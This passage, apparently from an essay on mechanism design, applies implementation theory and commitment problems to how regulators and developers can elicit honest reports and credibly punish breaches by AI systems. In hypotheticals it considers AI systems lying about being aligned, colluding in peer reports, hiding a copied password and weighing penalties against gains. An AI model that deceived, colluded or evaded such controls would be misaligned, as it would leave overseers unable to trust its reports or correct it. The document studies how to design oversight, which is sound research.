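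Now suppose the good is worth 10. After a challenge, the buyer would refuse to pay 12 for it, so the seller would lose 9 by challenging but gain 10 by accepting the report, and therefore accepts. The buyer breaks even by reporting 10 and would lose 4 by reporting 14, so the buyer again tells the truth. At each point one choice is strictly better than the other, so no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists.

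The offer of 12 tests the buyer's honesty. Because 12 is between the two possible values, a buyer who lied wants to accept and a buyer who told the truth wants to refuse.

When the good is worth 14, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer lies. The buyer reports 10 and plans to refuse any offer at 12. The seller expects a refusal and accepts the report, and neither would do better by switching strategy alone. But the plan to refuse is an empty threat, like the overseer's in the two-move game, so subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium.

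The seller decides whether to begin the punishment, which meets both the follow-through and deterrence conditions. It meets the first because the seller ends up 11 better off by challenging a lie than by letting it pass. It meets the second because an unchallenged lie gains the buyer only 4, while a challenge leaves the buyer 11 worse off than if the lie had gone unchallenged. The punishment would still deter lying if the seller challenged only two lies in five.

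### What the theorem covers

The stages are necessary because no game in which the parties move once and simultaneously could produce this price as its only Nash equilibrium outcome. If one did, then when the good is worth 10, the game would have an equilibrium that ends in a sale at 10, and neither party could do better by changing its move. If the good is worth 14 instead, the buyer finds a certain sale at 10 more attractive compared with not getting the good, and still ranks prices the same way. The seller cares only about the money. Neither party has gained a reason to switch, so a sale at 10 is still an equilibrium outcome, although the price should now be 14.

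The economist Eric Maskin showed in 1977 that this obstacle is general. A one-shot game can implement a rule only if the rule is *Maskin monotonic*, meaning that when people's preferences change, it keeps an outcome that has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Rules that charge people according to how much they benefit usually fail this condition. Moore and Repullo give the example of households that contribute to a bridge according to its value to them.

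Games with stages avoid most of this limit. Moore and Repullo proved that, where the parties all value something divisible such as money, a game of at most three stages can implement almost any rule as its only subgame-perfect outcome. With three or more parties, it can implement any rule that picks a single outcome in each situation, but with two, the designer may also need to be able to waste resources. In the worked case, the waste is the unsold good and the 18 that the parties lose after a refused offer.

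The proof assumes that the facts are *common knowledge*, meaning that the parties know them, know that the others know them, and so on without end. It also assumes that each party expects the others to choose rationally at every later stage, and that the parties can pay the fines. Moore and Repullo assume that every outcome in the game is feasible, including outcomes that should never occur, and acknowledge that infeasible outcomes are a difficult problem. For example, a fine is infeasible if it would bankrupt a small AI company before the company could pay it.

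### The party that holds the fines

The seller starts the punishment but does not impose it. A third party has to collect 9 from the buyer, pass it to the seller or keep it, collect 9 from the seller after a refusal, and make sure a refused offer ends without a sale. The theory assumes this party always does so. Moore and Repullo justify the assumption by saying the parties can enforce the game as a contract, even though they cannot enforce a contract about the facts themselves.

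The enforcement needed in the worked case depends on which payment is at risk. If the third party collects the buyer's fine with probability *r*, a buyer who lies about a good worth 14 expects 2 − 9*r* after a challenge. Honesty yields zero, so lying is worse than honesty only if *r* is greater than 2/9. Collection could therefore fail quite often without making lying profitable. The seller's fine matters less, because a seller who challenges a true report already loses the sale at 10.

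The ban on a later sale matters more. If the buyer expects to get the good at 10 after refusing 12, the threat to refuse becomes credible, and the seller has less reason to challenge. The ban faces a renegotiation problem because both parties would want to make that deal after a refusal.

When a regulator oversees a developer, the third party might be a court or the regulator itself. The third party collects 18 from each refused offer and nothing when everyone is honest, so a regulator that can keep its fines would benefit from disputes. When a developer oversees AI systems, the developer has to be the third party, because nobody else controls the systems' rewards. In both cases, the designer has moved the commitment problem from whoever discovers the breach to whoever holds the money. This can be an improvement, since collecting a fine is usually less painful than closing a factory, but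 whoever holds the money still has to be reliable.

### When the parties are almost certain

Aghion and colleagues tested how much the result depends on common knowledge by replacing it with signals that are nearly always right. In their first example, the buyer's signal about the value is much more accurate than the seller's. For instance, suppose the two values are equally likely, the seller's signal is wrong about one time in 100, and the buyer's is wrong about one time in 10,000.

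If the buyer always reports honestly, a seller who has a high signal but hears a report of 10 infers that the buyer had a low signal. Because the buyer's signal is much more accurate than the seller's, the seller puts the chance that the good is worth 14 at about one in 200. The buyer would almost certainly refuse if challenged, so the seller accepts the report. But a buyer with a high signal can foresee this, report 10 and keep the gain of 4, so honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium.

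Lowering the error rate does not help. The buyer's accuracy improves faster than the seller's, so the seller becomes even more willing to trust the report over its own signal. Aghion and colleagues also show that letting the parties randomise does not solve the problem, since no sequence of equilibria approaches honesty as the error rate approaches zero.

In their second example, the low signal is probably right whenever the two signals disagree. In one equilibrium, the buyer always reports 10 and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would infer that the seller had seen a low signal, conclude that the good was worth 10, and refuse the offer. The seller expects this refusal and so doesn't challenge. The buyer's threat to refuse, which was empty under common knowledge, becomes credible with a tiny amount of doubt.

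They prove a general version for games with finitely many situations and moves. If such a game implements a rule that is not Maskin monotonic, some arbitrarily small doubts will give the game a bad equilibrium. The rules at risk are therefore the ones that needed a game with stages.

Not every small doubt is harmful. A Bank of England working paper, *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), argues that people typically know their own preferences better than others do, and it restricts the doubts it considers accordingly. That restriction is reasonable, but truth-telling would still fail in the worked case, because the buyer knows their own value best even under the harmful doubt in the first example.

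### Buyers who feared an unjustified challenge

Philippe Aghion, Richard Holden and two experimental economists tested the three-stage game on people in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2016). They recruited 348 students in Melbourne for their main sessions and divided them into buyers and sellers. Each pair traded a container worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who reported its value and paid half the reported amount. If the seller challenged the report, the buyer was fined 25 and offered the container at a price of 25 after a low report or 75 after a high one. Unlike in the worked case, the seller could also challenge a high report.

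Buyers and sellers each learned about the container by seeing a ball drawn from it. The ball's colour revealed the value for certain in half of the twenty rounds and was right either 95 or 90 per cent of the time in the other half.

| Accuracy of the signal | Buyers who reported low after a high signal | Sellers with a high signal who challenged a low report | Sellers with a low signal who challenged a low report |
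|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 90% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

With perfect information, the last two stages worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged most lies, and buyers who had lied accepted the offer more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet buyers lied in nearly a third of their reports after a high signal, and they still lied in about a quarter of them in the last four rounds.

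Buyers seem to have lied because they feared being challenged even if they told the truth. A buyer who truthfully reported that a good was worth 70 gained 35 if the seller did not challenge, but lost at least 25 if the seller did. A buyer who lied could secure at least 20 by accepting the offer if the seller challenged. In a follow-up with 90 participants, the experimenters paid buyers for accurate predictions. On average, buyers predicted that sellers would challenge 30.4 per cent of true high reports and 58.7 per cent of lies, when the actual rates were 9.1 and 85.0 per cent.

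Given those average beliefs, a buyer would expect about 17 from telling the truth and about 37 from lying. At the actual rates, telling the truth was worth about 30 and lying about 26. Most buyers who told the truth believed that lying would pay better, so much of their honesty probably came from a dislike of lying. Buyers who habitually lied could not correct their beliefs because they never saw what followed an honest report.

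The experimenters checked this explanation by removing the seller's right to challenge a high report. Among participants with some experience, lying fell to 7.1 per cent with perfect information, but was still 27.0 per cent with a signal that was right 90 per cent of the time. A designer should therefore remove any challenge the game does not need, but cannot expect this to deal with uncertainty about the facts.

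Even an error rate of 1 per cent produced about as many lies as one of 5 per cent, partly because doubt makes unjustified challenges profitable. Suppose a buyer honestly reports a low signal, is challenged, and concludes that the seller saw a high one. If both signals are equally accurate, the container is worth 45 on average, so the buyer should accept the offer at 25. The seller then profits from challenging an honest buyer.

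### Buyers who retaliated

A buyer can also refuse the offer out of anger. In the worked case, a buyer who lied and was rightly challenged gives up 2 by refusing. The seller then loses 9 instead of gaining 21, a difference of 30, so the buyer gives up about 0.07 units for each unit of harm to the seller.

*Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) reports an experiment in which sellers first chose how much effort to put into a good, which determined its value to the buyer. The buyer then reported that value as one of several levels, under rules much like those above. Most buyers understated it slightly. Sellers seldom challenged these small lies, and rightly so, because buyers refused about 80 per cent of the offers that followed a challenge. When a buyer refused, both parties paid large fines and no trade took place. Given the choice, most pairs opted out of the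 game.

Simple mistakes do not explain the refusals well, because confused buyers would also have accepted offers they should have refused. Two weeks earlier, a questionnaire had measured participants' taste for retaliation, and buyers who scored high on it told more small lies. Presumably these buyers knew they would refuse and expected sellers to guess this.

Two adjustments helped only a little. With a stronger incentive to be truthful, buyers told fewer small lies, but many still refused offers after a challenge, and only 35 per cent of pairs chose to keep the game. When the experimenters instead reduced the fine, buyers still refused 65 per cent of the offers that followed challenges to small lies, and only 34.5 per cent of reports were true.

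Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, give a formula for the price of retaliation. Let *v* be the good's value, *o* the price offered after a challenge, and *F*<sub>B</sub> and *F*<sub>S</sub> the fines on the buyer and the seller. The buyer refuses if willing to pay more than

(*v* − *o*) / (*o* + *F*<sub>B</sub> + *F*<sub>S</sub>)

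to cost the seller one unit. In the worked case this is 2/30. A seller who expects a refusal is in a much worse position. Challenging anyway would cost the seller 19 and the buyer 13, so the seller would have to be willing to pay about 1.5 units for each unit of harm. Cheap retaliation by the buyer therefore deters the seller, and the seller has no comparably cheap way to answer it.

The formula also helps to reconcile the two experiments. In the one by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, refusing a rightful challenge cost the buyer 45 and the seller 75, so the buyer paid 0.60 for each unit the seller lost. Few buyers refused at that price. The same paper reports estimates from the other experiment's data that people will pay between 0.17 and 0.46 per unit. By that measure, many human buyers would refuse in the worked case, and its only equilibrium would predict their behavior poorly.

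A designer can make retaliation more expensive for the buyer, but only to a limited extent. Suppose we drop the seller's fine, offer the good at just over 10, and fine the buyer just over 4. Honesty is still the only subgame-perfect outcome, and refusing now costs the buyer almost 4 and the seller about 14. The buyer therefore loses almost 0.29 for each unit the seller loses, which is more than before but still within the estimated range. The change also shrinks the buyer's loss from lying to almost nothing. Fehr and colleagues prove that every game of this standard form in which the price depends on the good's value fails for some degree of vindictiveness.

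Fehr, Powell and Wilkening later redesigned the game, and report in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021) that the new version achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. They chose its payments so that sellers feel aggrieved exactly when they should challenge. A seller's wish to retaliate then counteracts the fear that the buyer will retaliate. The redesign is encouraging, although in their theoretical comparison it does not beat the standard game in every respect. Other economists, including Chen, Holden and colleagues in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (2023), have continued to look for a workable version.

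### One AI system challenging another

Suppose a developer oversees two AI systems and gives both points to spend on computing time. System B holds a block of time that is worth either 14 or 10 points to system A's task, and both systems know which. A reports the value, B may challenge the report, and the developer collects the fines in points. If the systems act to gain points, the argument from the worked case applies unchanged.

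Points have some advantages over money. The developer can create them, so it can make sure neither system runs out, and it gains nothing by collecting them. The hard part for the developer comes after a refused offer, when the rules require it to leave a block of computing time idle even though A could use it.

Reports of misconduct are harder to elicit. The third stage works only if the truth changes what the reporting party wants. Suppose the developer wants to find out whether A copied a password. If A wants the same things either way, no offer will separate a guilty system from an innocent one. The designer has to find a choice that the two would make differently. For example, a system that still has the password might give up points to stop the developer from changing it, while a system without the password would not. Such a choice may be hard to find for many kinds of misconduct.

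B must also give its own points more weight than A's. When B makes a rightful challenge, it gains 11 points and A loses 11. If B gives both systems' points equal weight, the gain and loss cancel out, and B has no reason to challenge. Two copies of one model working towards a shared goal could weigh points this way, so a developer that relies on challenges should give the reviewing system a separate objective and test whether the system pursues it.

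The result on small doubts is especially relevant here because a system that has just written a program will often have better information about it than the system that reviews it. A reviewer that expects honest reports will then tend to discount evidence of its own that conflicts with a report, as the seller did. The developer can reduce this problem by giving the reviewer independent access to the facts, such as logs of what the first system did.

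More capable systems might not avoid the failures seen in the laboratory. In the first experiment, the students handled the last two stages well, but the game failed because they expected the worst of each other. A developer could show each system the record of past challenges, which would correct overly pessimistic expectations if the system used the record. Whether AI systems would retaliate as the students did in the second experiment is a separate question that needs testing.

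A regulator overseeing a developer could use the same structure, with an outside tester as challenger. The regulator would again need an offer that an honest developer refuses and a dishonest one accepts. Liability insurance could serve as this offer, because a developer that has privately found its model to be dangerous should be willing to pay more for cover. The laboratory results are more directly worrying here because people make the decisions. If a developer can fight a justified challenge with little harm to itself and great harm to the tester, testers will learn not to bring challenges.

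### Scoring systems on what they predict about their peers

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) proposes a mechanism for AI systems that needs neither a challenge stage nor shared knowledge of the facts. The designer, most naturally an AI developer, does not know what its systems want or what they can do. Each system knows both things about itself. It can hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but it cannot fake one it lacks. The designer asks the systems to report their types, meaning their preferences, abilities and information, and rewards them according to what they report and do.

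In the peer discipline example, systems of different types may expect different things of their peers. The designer exploits this with a *proper scoring rule*, which rewards forecasts so that the forecaster expects the highest score from stating its true belief.

In a simple version, a system is either aligned, meaning it wants what the developer wants, or misaligned. An aligned system thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its peer is aligned, and a misaligned one thinks the chance is 40 per cent. The developer therefore treats a report of "aligned" as a forecast of 80 per cent and a report of "misaligned" as a forecast of 40 per cent. It compares the forecast with the peer's report and fines the system *K* times the square of the error. If the peer is honest, a misaligned system that claims to be aligned expects to lose an extra *K* × (0.8 − 0.4)², or 0.16*K*. If passing as aligned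 is worth 4 to it, any *K* above 25 makes honesty the better choice.

Once the reports are honest, the developer knows what each system wants and can choose further rewards that cancel the system's own preferences and make the desired action the best one. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the developer can implement any outcome when systems hold distinct beliefs about each other. They assume that rewards are free and unlimited, so *K* can be as large as necessary. They offer the result as a benchmark and acknowledge that present AI systems may lack sophisticated beliefs about other systems' beliefs.

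The simple version shows two ways the method can fail. If both types expect the same of their peers, their forecasts are identical and the score cannot distinguish them, however large *K* is. The systems can also lie together. If the peer reports "aligned" whatever the truth is, a forecast of 80 per cent is closer to that report than one of 40 per cent, so both types do best by claiming to be aligned, and a larger *K* strengthens the incentive to lie. Excluding all such equilibria was the main achievement of Moore and Repullo's game, but Bergemann and colleagues leave that task for future work.

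They also keep the assumption that the designer commits to the reward schedule before the systems report, which is a demanding assumption for a developer. Suppose a system honestly reports that it is misaligned because it was promised a reward for honesty. The developer then has a strong reason to retrain it and little reason to give the reward, so a system that can predict this would do better to claim that it is aligned.

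## Writing rules when the rule-maker must also choose to apply them

The promised reward for honesty and the ban on a later sale are both weak because whoever has to apply them would rather do something else when the time comes. If the rule-maker can decide again after reading the reports, it will ignore the rule whenever another response suits it better, and the agents will expect this when they decide what to report.

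### A regulator that reads the reports and then decides

In standard implementation theory, the designer writes an *outcome function*, which assigns an outcome to every combination of reports, and then makes no further choices. In *The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player*, Baliga, Corchon and Sjöström (1997) replace this function with a two-stage game in which the designer, whom they call the planner, chooses the outcome.

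1. At least three agents, who all know the true state of affairs, send messages at the same time.
2. The planner, who does not know it, reads the messages, updates her beliefs and picks the outcome she likes best given those beliefs.

Messages take no resources to send and bind nobody. This is a *signalling game*, in which a message matters only through its effect on the uninformed party's beliefs.

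Suppose a regulator oversees a developer whose new model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The developer and two testing firms know which it is. The regulator can ban the model, restrict its sale or allow it, and values the results as follows.

| Response | Model dangerous | Model safe | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Restrict | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Allow | 0 | 10 | 5 |

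With full information, the regulator would ban a dangerous model and allow a safe one. With no information, it restricts the model. It bans a model only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 70 per cent, and allows one only if it thinks the chance is below 30 per cent.

A regulator that can commit to its rules could also threaten to revoke both testing firms' licences if their reports disagreed. Without that commitment, a regulator that needs the firms next year would not carry out the threat, whatever it believed about the model, so the threat is not credible.

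Honest reporting is still an equilibrium. If all three tell the truth and the regulator believes the majority, none of them can change the outcome by lying alone. But there is also an equilibrium in which all three always call the model safe, so the regulator learns nothing and restricts the model. If it treats any unexpected message as equally uninformative, nobody gains by sending one. Such "babbling" equilibria always exist. Baliga and colleagues therefore prove that, without a further limit on beliefs, a planner can be sure of the right outcome only if the same outcome is right in every state, which makes the reports unnecessary.

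### Claims that the regulator should believe

They add a limit that builds on earlier work by the economists Farrell, Grossman and Perry. Suppose one witness breaks the pattern and claims that the model is dangerous. The claim is *reliable* if the witness would gain from being believed when it is true but not when it is false. The regulator must believe a reliable claim, so an equilibrium survives only if nobody can make a reliable objection to it.

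The outcome now depends on what the witnesses want. Suppose the developer pays the testing firms a share of its sales, so that all three witnesses prefer free sale to restriction and restriction to a ban, whether or not the model is safe. They would then always like the regulator to believe that the model is safe, so that claim is not reliable, and none of them would want the regulator to believe that it is unsafe. The babbling equilibrium survives, and the regulator restricts every model.

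Now suppose one firm would be liable for the harm done by a dangerous model that it had tested. It prefers a ban to restriction if the model is dangerous, but prefers restriction if the model is safe, because it still earns something from restricted sales. The regulator should therefore believe this firm when it reports that the model is dangerous. One firm whose preference depends on the model's safety is enough to eliminate the babbling equilibrium, and the regulator learns the truth in every equilibrium that remains.

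Baliga and colleagues call their general condition *reliable monotonicity*. It requires that whenever the agents could sustain a pattern of concealment that leads the planner to choose the wrong outcome in some state, at least one agent has a reliable objection in at least one state. The planner chooses the right outcome in every surviving equilibrium if and only if this condition holds.

The condition neither implies Maskin's nor follows from it. A committed designer can reward an objector with an outcome that attracts the objector only if the objection is true. An uncommitted planner can use that outcome only if she would choose it herself under some belief, so some rules that work with commitment fail without it. Other rules work only without commitment. For example, if all three witnesses call every model safe, a fixed list that allows any model they all call safe would allow dangerous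 ones too, while a planner who knows that they always say so would ignore them.

When there are more than two states, one witness's credibility can depend on what the others say. Baliga and colleagues give a three-state example in which a witness's true claim is believable only after the other witnesses' messages have ruled out a state in which that witness would make the same claim falsely. A testing firm that gives a vague report may therefore keep another witness's true warning from being believed.

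All this requires the planner to understand the agents' language and to know which reporting pattern they follow. A regulator with years of filings from the same firms might manage that, but a new one probably could not.

### Giving a committed designer a move

Baliga and Sjöström (1999), in *Interactive Implementation*, instead kept the designer bound to the mechanism but let it take part. The agents report whether a model is safe or dangerous, and at the same time the designer announces how it thinks they are reporting. If they always report the opposite of the truth, the designer says so and the mechanism reverses their answers. If they give the same report in both cases, the designer announces that, which starts a contest in which the agent who names the highest number gets its favourite outcome. Someone can always name a higher number, so there is generally no equilibrium in which the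 agents' reports are uninformative.

This can work even if the agents want the same things in both states, because the designer wants different things in each. It makes many new rules possible, including in many cases the utilitarian rule, which no designer that merely watches can implement. That rule maximises total welfare, so it depends on how strongly people want things.

But Baliga and Sjöström assume that the designer is irrevocably committed and that nobody renegotiates a bad result. Their example is a judge, who follows a fixed procedure and uses judgement within it. A regulator in the same position might benefit, but the 1997 game still applies to a regulator that can discard the result of its own procedure.

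### How information can remove a threat

*Credible Implementation* (Corchon, Chakravorti and Wilkie, working paper 1993, journal version 2006) proposes a simpler test of credibility. As Baliga and colleagues describe it, whoever runs the mechanism draws no conclusions from the messages, but may choose only outcomes that the rule would prescribe in at least one state. The test therefore excludes any punishment that would be the wrong response to every possible set of facts.

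They apply it to exchange economies, in which people trade goods they already own. A designer can still credibly implement the rule that accepts every efficient allocation except the dictatorial ones (roughly, those that give everything to one person). However, no credible mechanism can implement any rule they class as fair, or any efficient rule that leaves everyone at least as well off as before trading. These negative results also hold under weaker versions of the test.

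Corchon and colleagues also conclude that a designer can be worse off with "too much" information. The definition suggests why. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a small chance that all of a developer's products are dangerous, in which case it should withdraw them all. Its rule then sometimes prescribes total withdrawal, so the regulator can use that outcome to punish contradictory reports. If an inspection rules out that possibility, total withdrawal is never the right response, and the regulator can no longer threaten it.

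This depends on a lenient test of whether a threat is credible. A planner who learns from the reports would withdraw everything only if their contradictions made her think that doing so was probably necessary. A regulator that cancelled an inspection to preserve such a threat would give up information for a punishment that few developers would believe.

### When another agent wants to punish

Some punishments need no commitment from the designer because another agent would carry them out willingly. In *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, Salcedo (2012) shows this with two suspects in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor gets 4 and the other gets 0. When they choose once and simultaneously, both confess.

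Suppose instead that their lawyer visits them in random order. The lawyer recommends silence, but if the first suspect has confessed, recommends that the second confess too. A suspect who confesses has an even chance of being first. If the suspect is first, the other learns of the confession and also confesses, so the first gets 1. If the suspect is second, the other has already stayed silent, so confessing yields 4. The average is 2.5, less than the 3 from staying silent, so both stay silent. The punishment is credible because a suspect who knows that the other has confessed is better off confessing.

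A developer could try the same with two AI systems by controlling the order in which they act and what each sees. But the lawyer in this model has no interests and follows instructions, whereas a developer might prefer to hide a breach from the second system. It would then face a commitment problem again, this time about whether it will disclose the breach.

### The smallest pledge that is enough

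So far the designer has been either fully bound or not bound at all. *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games* (Barthélemy and Mengus, 2024) analyses the cases in between. In the model, a government announces how it will respond to whatever the private sector does. Many households or firms then act, and the government chooses its response. If it departs from the announcement, it incurs a fixed loss, κ, which measures its ability to commit and ranges from zero, where the announcement is irrelevant, to infinity, where the government is fully committed.

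The *cost of controllability*, ρ, determines how large κ must be to leave only the best outcome that the government can sustain. For each undesired action, consider the government responses that would have made it unprofitable for an individual to take that action, and the smallest loss the government could incur by choosing one of them over its best response at that point. The largest of these smallest losses, over all undesired actions, is ρ. The government gets a unique equilibrium if κ is greater than ρ, but not if κ is smaller.

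In many games where everyone can adjust their choices by small amounts, ρ is zero, so any positive κ is enough. Bank bailouts are the main example. In a crisis, a central bank can rescue banks by cutting interest rates. If banks expect a deep cut, they keep little cash, which makes the deep cut the central bank's best response. Many different expectations can be self-fulfilling in this way.

A promise never to rescue anyone would be hard to keep. Barthélemy and Mengus suggest promising a rescue slightly less generous than the one the banks prepared for. For example, if the banks prepare for an interest rate of 1 per cent, the central bank sets 1.1. Each bank would then have done better to keep a little more cash, so preparing for 1 per cent is no longer an equilibrium, and the same applies to every other expected bailout. The central bank can keep this promise because 1.1 is almost as good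 for it as 1. They admit that the central bank might have difficulty finding out what banks expect, and that the promise works only if banks respond to small changes.

A developer overseeing one AI system can do a similar calculation. In the earlier example, the system gains 4 from a breach. If the developer suspends it, the system loses 10 and the developer's payoff is −3. If the developer withdraws some permissions instead, the system loses 5 and the developer's payoff is 1.

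| Detection rate | Responses available | Cheapest response that deters | Breaking the pledge must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All three | Withdraw some permissions | No pledge needed |
| 75% | All three | Suspend | 4 |
| 75% | Suspend or let it pass | Suspend | 3 |
| 75% | Any degree of withdrawal | Withdraw slightly more | About 0.27 |

The threshold for suspension is 4, as found earlier. It falls to 3 if the developer cannot withdraw permissions, because doing nothing is then the most tempting way to break the pledge.

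The last row applies if the developer can adjust the withdrawal in small steps and its net benefit falls steadily from 1 when the system loses 5 to −3 when it loses 10. At a detection rate of 75 per cent, the system must lose a little more than 5.33 to be deterred. Imposing that loss leaves the developer only about 0.27 worse off than its favourite response would. A developer with a weak pledge should therefore look for the mildest response that deters before it tries to strengthen the pledge.

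This conclusion assumes that a developer loses as much from a small departure from its pledge as from a large one, which may be wrong. A developer that promised to withdraw eleven permissions and withdrew ten might lose almost nothing, because few people would notice. A slightly harsher promise then needs a clear threshold, so that outsiders can tell when the developer has broken the promise.

A breach is often all or nothing, and such choices usually make ρ positive. Fixed costs or poor information about what the agents did can also make it positive. Repetition can even increase the commitment a government needs, because the private sector may coordinate on treating the government worse in future if it keeps its word than if it breaks it.

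Barthélemy and Mengus suggest several sources of κ, including damage to reputation, the difficulty of changing a law, and courts that require reasons for a change of course. The last two may be substantial for a regulator overseeing a developer. A developer overseeing its own AI system faces neither unless someone else imposes them.

### Committing to a range of responses

An overseer may be able to rule out some responses without committing to a single one. Baliga and colleagues suggest that a planner could be better off binding herself to a "constitution" that limits her choices. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) argue in *The Limits of Limited Commitment* that such limits can also make her worse off.

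In one model, a leader first picks one set of actions from a given menu of sets. The leader and a follower then act simultaneously, and the leader must choose an action from that set. If the menu divides the leader's actions into non-overlapping intervals, such as low, medium and high, the leader does at least as well as in the worst equilibrium with no commitment, and no better than with full commitment. Other menus can leave the leader worse off than with no commitment.

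In one example, two competing firms choose how much to produce. Without commitment, the leader produces 5/11 and earns about 0.12. With full commitment, it would produce 1 and earn 0.4. Suppose it must instead choose between two sets of quantities, one containing those above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and the other containing all the rest. If the follower expects the leader to produce only 1/8 after choosing the second set, the follower will produce a lot. The leader's best choice in the second set is then 1/8, because the moderate quantities it would prefer are all in the first set. The leader therefore chooses the first set, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.08.

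The example fits punishment only loosely, because an enforcer usually acts after seeing the breach, but it is still a warning against penalty scales with gaps in the middle. A regulator that can issue only a trivial fine or a ruinous one may find that developers expect the trivial one, and it has no moderate penalty to prove them wrong. Bizzotto and colleagues note that a leader who is free not to commit can always secure at least the lowest payoff available without commitment. An overseer choosing among imperfect commitments should therefore keep the option of not committing if it can.

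### When the agent cannot see how firmly the overseer is bound

An outsider often can't tell how much an overseer would lose by breaking its word. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies this problem for a principal who promises a payment and may later refuse to make it. In the paper's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. A borrower who defaults loses an endowment to the investor, so one with a large endowment is more likely to repay. Only the borrower knows how large the endowment is.

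Suppose four borrowers in five are strong, with an endowment above 0.3, and the rest are weak, with 0.1. In one equilibrium, all of them offer 50 per cent interest, the investor lends 0.2, and the weak ones default. But a strong borrower could offer just under 20 per cent. If the investor took this as a sign of strength, it would lend almost as much as before, and the borrower would save on interest. A weak borrower would not gain from making the same offer, since it never pays interest and would get a slightly smaller loan. The investor should therefore conclude that the borrower is strong, and the equilibrium breaks down.

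Li proves that this reasoning eliminates all terms except the weakest borrower's. Here, every borrower offers about 9 per cent and earns about 0.08, compared with 0.1 for strong borrowers and 0.3 for weak ones in the equilibrium that broke down. More generally, every principal gets only the payoff it would get if everyone knew it had the least commitment power. Disclosure before the contract helps only if it can rule out the weakest type.

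If this result carries over to AI systems, a developer that promises to reward a system for admitting a fault, and would keep that promise but cannot prove it, will get no more honesty than the least trustworthy developer would.

The result does not seem to apply to threats. A developer that promises a reward must deliver it when the system does what was asked, but one that threatens a punishment has nothing to carry out while the system complies. Firm and lax developers can therefore make the same threat, and neither has a reason to announce anything else, so the system has to respond to the average punishment it expects across the two types. Suppose the detection rate is 75 per cent, and a firm developer would suspend the system after a breach while a lax one would only withdraw permissions. The system complies as long as it puts the chance of facing a firm developer above 1 in 15. Hidden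 commitment power may thus be quite valuable when the pledge is a threat, at least until someone tests the threat.

### When a reward rule binds the developer

A developer that rewards an AI system over a long task can threaten to withhold later payments if the system misbehaves early on. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who commits to such threats in advance. The principal sees the results of each step but not the agent's actions, and cannot make negative payments. The paper contrasts this with other work from 2024 that looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the principal chooses the best contract afresh at every step, which rules out the threats.

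In a simple example, an AI system first chooses whether to test a program, at a cost of 1, and the developer sees its choice. The system then finishes the program either carefully, at a cost of 1, or carelessly, at no cost. The developer cannot see which, only whether the program works. Careful work always succeeds, and careless work succeeds half the time. A working program is worth 10. We assume that the system does what the developer wants when it is indifferent.

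The developer must pay 2 for success to get careful work. This leaves the system with a surplus of 1, because even careless work would earn it 1 on average. A committed developer can use that surplus by paying the 2 only if the system also ran the tests. The system then runs them, and the developer still pays 2 in total.

An uncommitted developer cannot do this. If the system skips the tests, the developer would still rather pay for careful work and be left with 8 than withhold payment and get an average of 5 from careless work. The system can foresee this, so the developer has to pay another 1 for the tests. The threat would be credible only if the developer lost at least 3 by not carrying it out.

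A principal cannot make such threats with rules that depend only on the current stage of the task, because those rules ignore how the system got there. Bollini and colleagues show that even finding an approximately best rule of this kind is computationally intractable. Rules that use the whole history are easier to compute, because a single number, the future payoff the principal has promised the agent, can summarize the history.

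Automating the rule does not by itself commit the developer to it. Baliga and colleagues remark that in standard theory a machine could run the mechanism, but the owner of a machine can usually reprogram it. An automated reward rule commits the developer if the software applies the penalty without waiting for approval and the developer would lose more by changing the rule or discarding the result than by letting the penalty stand.

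Within a single training run, a developer can meet these conditions quite easily. The penalty is a number that software subtracts from a score, so applying it takes almost no effort, and nobody reviews each case. After the run, if the penalised system is less useful, the developer may be tempted to soften the penalty and train again, or to go back to an earlier version. A rule may therefore bind the developer for one run but not for the next. If a second algorithm keeps re-optimising the rewards during the run, as in the auditing scheme of Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, the process is fully automatic but the developer has not committed to any particular penalty.

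A system that learns only by trial and error learns nothing from a penalty that never happens, so the developer has to let it commit some breaches in training and penalise them. If the developer wants the penalty to deter breaches without ever being applied, it has to describe the penalty to the system instead, and must still be willing to apply it after training has ended.

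## Making a costly punishment credible and keeping it from being bargained away

For the threat to be credible, a developer that has described a suspension to its AI system must also want to impose it. In the running example it doesn't, because it gains 5 and loses 8 by suspending the system, which leaves it 3 worse off than if it ignored the breach. From here on, suppose that the developer cannot withdraw permissions selectively and must either suspend the system or do nothing. The system still gains 4 from a breach and loses 10 if suspended, and the developer detects nine breaches in ten.

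The developer can try to close the gap of 3 by reducing its own loss from suspension, automating suspension, threatening only a chance of suspension, or protecting a reputation. It should try these in roughly that order, because the later ones depend more on what the system believes about the developer.

### Reducing the enforcer's cost

Much of the cost of 8 comes from work that stops when the system is suspended. If a stand-by model can take over that work and cut the cost to 4, suspension leaves the developer 1 better off than doing nothing, so the developer would suspend the system even if it had promised nothing.

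The stand-by has to be ready before the breach. The developer pays for it even if it is never used, but by the time of a breach that money is already spent, so it is no longer a reason to avoid suspension.

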